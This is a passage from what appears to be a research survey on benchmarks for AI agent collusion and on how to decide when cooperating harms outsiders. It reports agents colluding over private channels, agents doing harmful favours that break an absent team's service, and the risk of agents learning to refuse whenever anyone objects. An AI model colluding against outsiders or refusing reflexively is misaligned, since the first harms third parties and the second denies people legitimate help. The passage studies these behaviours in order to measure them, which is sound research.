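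FavorBench also pairs each trap with a matched version in which no absent team depends on the code. Comparing the two versions would give rates like the two in the ten-episode example, as long as safe favours on trap tasks counted as harmless. The main results combine the two versions into a single rate of favours, so they do not show how much less often agents help when an outsider is at risk.

*Colosseum* instead measures how much the whole system loses when some of its agents collude. The agents work on a shared task, such as arranging patient transfers between hospitals. The researchers calculate the highest total reward the agents could have earned together and subtract the total they did earn. When the researchers can't calculate that maximum, they compare the agents' total with what the agents earn when none of them collude.

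A second measure, coalition advantage, compares colluders with the other agents by how much more reward each agent could have earned by changing only its own action. If the colluders could each have earned 1 more and the others 4 more, the coalition's advantage is 3. This measure can miss serious harm. Suppose two colluders take supplies worth 8 from two agents that cannot prevent it, and the supplies are worth just as much to the colluders. The total reward is unchanged. The victims could not have done better by acting differently, so coalition advantage records no loss for them either. Comparing the victims' rewards with and without the collusion would reveal the harm.

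The researchers gave two agents a private channel without telling them to collude, and repeated this with 19 models. Coalition advantage rose in 11 of them. This is weak evidence that private channels lead to collusion, because if the channel had no effect and the advantage were equally likely to rise or fall in each model, it would rise in 11 or more models about a third of the time. When the researchers told the pair to maximise their own joint reward, the advantage rose in 15 models. Under the same assumptions, it would rise in 15 or more only about one time in a hundred.

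### When excluding others is legitimate

One objection to counting outsiders' losses is that agents are sometimes right to cooperate at another party's expense. Two firms that develop a better product together take sales from a rival. In another Concordia scenario, two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders. An agent that refused to join because the raiders would suffer would be a poor ally, and its refusal would not show better judgement. An agent that bargains for a client should try to get a good price, even though the other side would prefer a different one.

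Subtracting every outsider's loss from the score would penalise all of this, but ignoring outsiders would leave cartels unpenalised. A score therefore needs a baseline for what outsiders are owed, and should count them as harmed only if they end up below it. The two-rate measure also needs a baseline, to decide which episodes are harmful.

Existing tests suggest several baselines for judging whether an outsider is harmed. FavorBench uses the outsider's payoff just before the act. Economists who estimate cartel overcharges use what customers would have paid if the firms had not cooperated. Colosseum similarly compares against the result without collusion, but its formal definition uses the highest total that everyone could have achieved. A designer could also use the rules of the activity, such as competition law or the duty to bargain honestly. The table shows whether the outsider counts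 as harmed under each baseline, assuming that the new product benefits customers more than it costs the rival and that raids destroy more than the raiders gain.

| Case | Outsider | State just before | No cooperation | Highest total | Rules of the activity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two firms develop a better product | rival | harmed | harmed | not harmed | not harmed |
| Two villages unite, and raiders go home with nothing | raiders | not harmed | harmed | not harmed | not harmed |
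| An agent gets its client a better price | buyer, who still gains from the deal | not harmed | harmed | not harmed | not harmed |
| Two sellers renew an old cartel | customers | not harmed | harmed | harmed | harmed |
| Two agents take someone's property and gain more than the owner loses | owner | harmed | harmed | not harmed | harmed |

A benchmark can easily compare an outsider's payoff just before and after the act, because it can measure both. But this comparison misses the harm done by the renewed cartel, whose customers were already paying too much. Comparing the outsider's payoff with what it would have been without cooperation detects that harm, but it also counts the raiders as victims. It also requires the benchmark to estimate a payoff it cannot measure.

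The highest-total standard allows for fair competition, since society may gain when a worse product loses. But it doesn't protect individual outsiders. An agent may take anything from someone as long as others gain more, and the person who loses has no claim to compensation.

The rules of the activity classify all five cases as most people would, because whoever wrote the rules had already made that judgement. Where the rules are bad or incomplete, so is the baseline. FIFA's rules gave Algeria no claim against the teams in Gijón, and some countries' laws have allowed cartels that overcharge only foreigners. Rules also draw distinctions that payoffs alone do not explain. Striking workers agree not to undercut one another, just as cartel members do, yet many countries allow strikes and forbid cartels. People usually defend the difference by pointing to workers' weaker bargaining position, which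 a benchmark would have to represent.

Even a simple game may not contain enough information to apply a baseline. CoopEval's payoffs are the same whether the travellers' objects were worth $5 each or $2 each. At $5 each, their joint claim of $10 is what the airline owes them, but at $2 each, cooperation lets them overcharge the airline by $6.

Designers can avoid much of this disagreement by choosing episodes in which the baselines agree, as they do in FavorBench's traps. A harmful favour leaves the absent team worse off than it was before and than it would have been without the favour. It also produces a lower total than the safe change would have, and any reasonable rule for a shared workplace would entitle the team to a working service. The 43.7% is therefore hard to defend as legitimate exclusion.

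But these are also the easiest cases for an agent that cares even slightly about outsiders, because the safe change gives the requesting agent everything it needs. Choudhury and colleagues call such cases "avoidable", and call a case "conflicting" when every possible favour harms someone. An agent could have a perfect record in avoidable cases and still sacrifice an outsider whenever helping its partner required it. To test for this, designers would have to include conflicting cases and justify a baseline for them. They could publish outsiders' payoffs next to the score so that readers who prefer another baseline can recalculate it. They would also need some episodes like the villages' alliance, in which the right choice leaves an outsider worse off. Otherwise, an agent could learn to refuse whenever anybody objects.
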